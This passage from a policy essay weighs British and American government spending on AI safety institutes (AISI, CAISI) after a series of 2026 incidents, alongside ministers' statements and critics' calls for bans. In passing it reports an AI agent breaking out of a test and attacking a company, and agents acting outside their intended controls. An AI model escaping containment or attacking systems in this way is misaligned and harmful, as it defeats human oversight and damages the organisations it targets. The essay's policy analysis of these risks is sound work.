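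The first response to that attack was to help a different agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026), which relays another outlet's reporting, describes Republicans moving to restore money and staff they had earlier voted to cut. This makes sense as a reaction to a break-in, since the agency helps organisations defend themselves against hacking, whether by a person or a model.

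In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about CAISI, which the administration had by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. They cited the incidents and asked for more expert staff, a broader mandate and federal test sites open to universities and independent evaluators.

Rounds has some say over the money because he sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, but Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. The incidents have changed what American politicians ask for but have so far not affected CAISI's funding.

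### An old concern or a new threat?

The October money could mean that the British government had been sincerely concerned about a catastrophe since 2023 but acted on that concern only when events made it politically easy. It could also mean that the government was responding to hackers and outages and gave little thought to the longer-term danger.

The mix of spending suggests that the government was worried about more than hacking. Of the £479 million for protection announced in the Treasury's October package and the Budget, about a third is for biosecurity, a third for cybersecurity, and a third for AISI and the unit that will respond to agents acting outside their intended controls. A government reacting only to cyberattacks would have had no reason to make biosecurity the largest item. An engineered pandemic is one of the catastrophes the Bletchley signatories had in mind, and none of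 the summer's incidents involved biology.

Statements by Narayan, the minister responsible, suggest a narrower concern. When a journalist asked him in September about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, he said people had to take such warnings seriously but that he was "much more focused on risks today", chiefly cybersecurity. He was also concerned about chemical and biological risks and about models going beyond their instructions, but thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to get from these to a threat to human existence.

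Narayan's position is consistent with the Bletchley warning, because the declaration never mentioned extinction and a catastrophe can kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival. His answer confirms, without any need to infer it from a budget, that the minister in charge of AI gives little weight to extinction. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10%, as the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger does, will find his priorities badly wrong, but not dishonest.

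By the end of November the government was speaking more directly about the longer term. AISI's two directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be good enough for much more capable systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

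When Burnham quoted the directors' letter to MPs, he also said that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He was clearly thinking about both present attacks and future loss of control.

An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a company is a small example of what the Bletchley signatories called "unintended issues of control". Money to catch such agents is useful now and might be useful in a worse emergency, but it will not answer the directors' question about much more capable systems. That requires research, and neither the Treasury nor AISI has published how much of the £120 million will fund it.

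Most likely, a few people in and around AISI had held the larger concern since 2023, and the incidents led those who decide budgets to listen to them. Burnham's surprise at how quickly the subject had grown fits this better than the idea that the whole government had been quietly waiting to act. American support for CAISI looks more like a reaction to present threats, although Cantwell and Rounds asked for tests of whether models try to escape their environments or break rules on their own.

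### Is money the right test?

Defenders of AISI can point to what it has done with a modest sum. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney calls it a template for other countries. Sunak, who created it, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". The same article compares £360 million of government money for AISI with about $10 million for CAISI. This exaggerates the difference, because the American sum is for one year, while the British sum is several times AISI's annual budget and so must cover a longer period.

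Some people in the institute have also given up money to work there. Ian Hogarth, its chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. Other staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. These choices are good evidence that the people who run AISI believe in its purpose, but they are not evidence of what the Treasury officials who set its budget believe.

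AISI's leaders do not claim that it is keeping up. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, said in May that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models. In September Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient". The following month he told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no British law obliged them to comply.

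Some critics consider the lack of legal power a more serious failing than any budget shortfall. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should ban the development of superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Enforcing a ban would require inspectors and intelligence work, but it might cost less than a large research programme. A country that followed Miotti's advice could therefore spend less on safety than one that doubled its institute's budget and let companies keep developing superintelligent AI.
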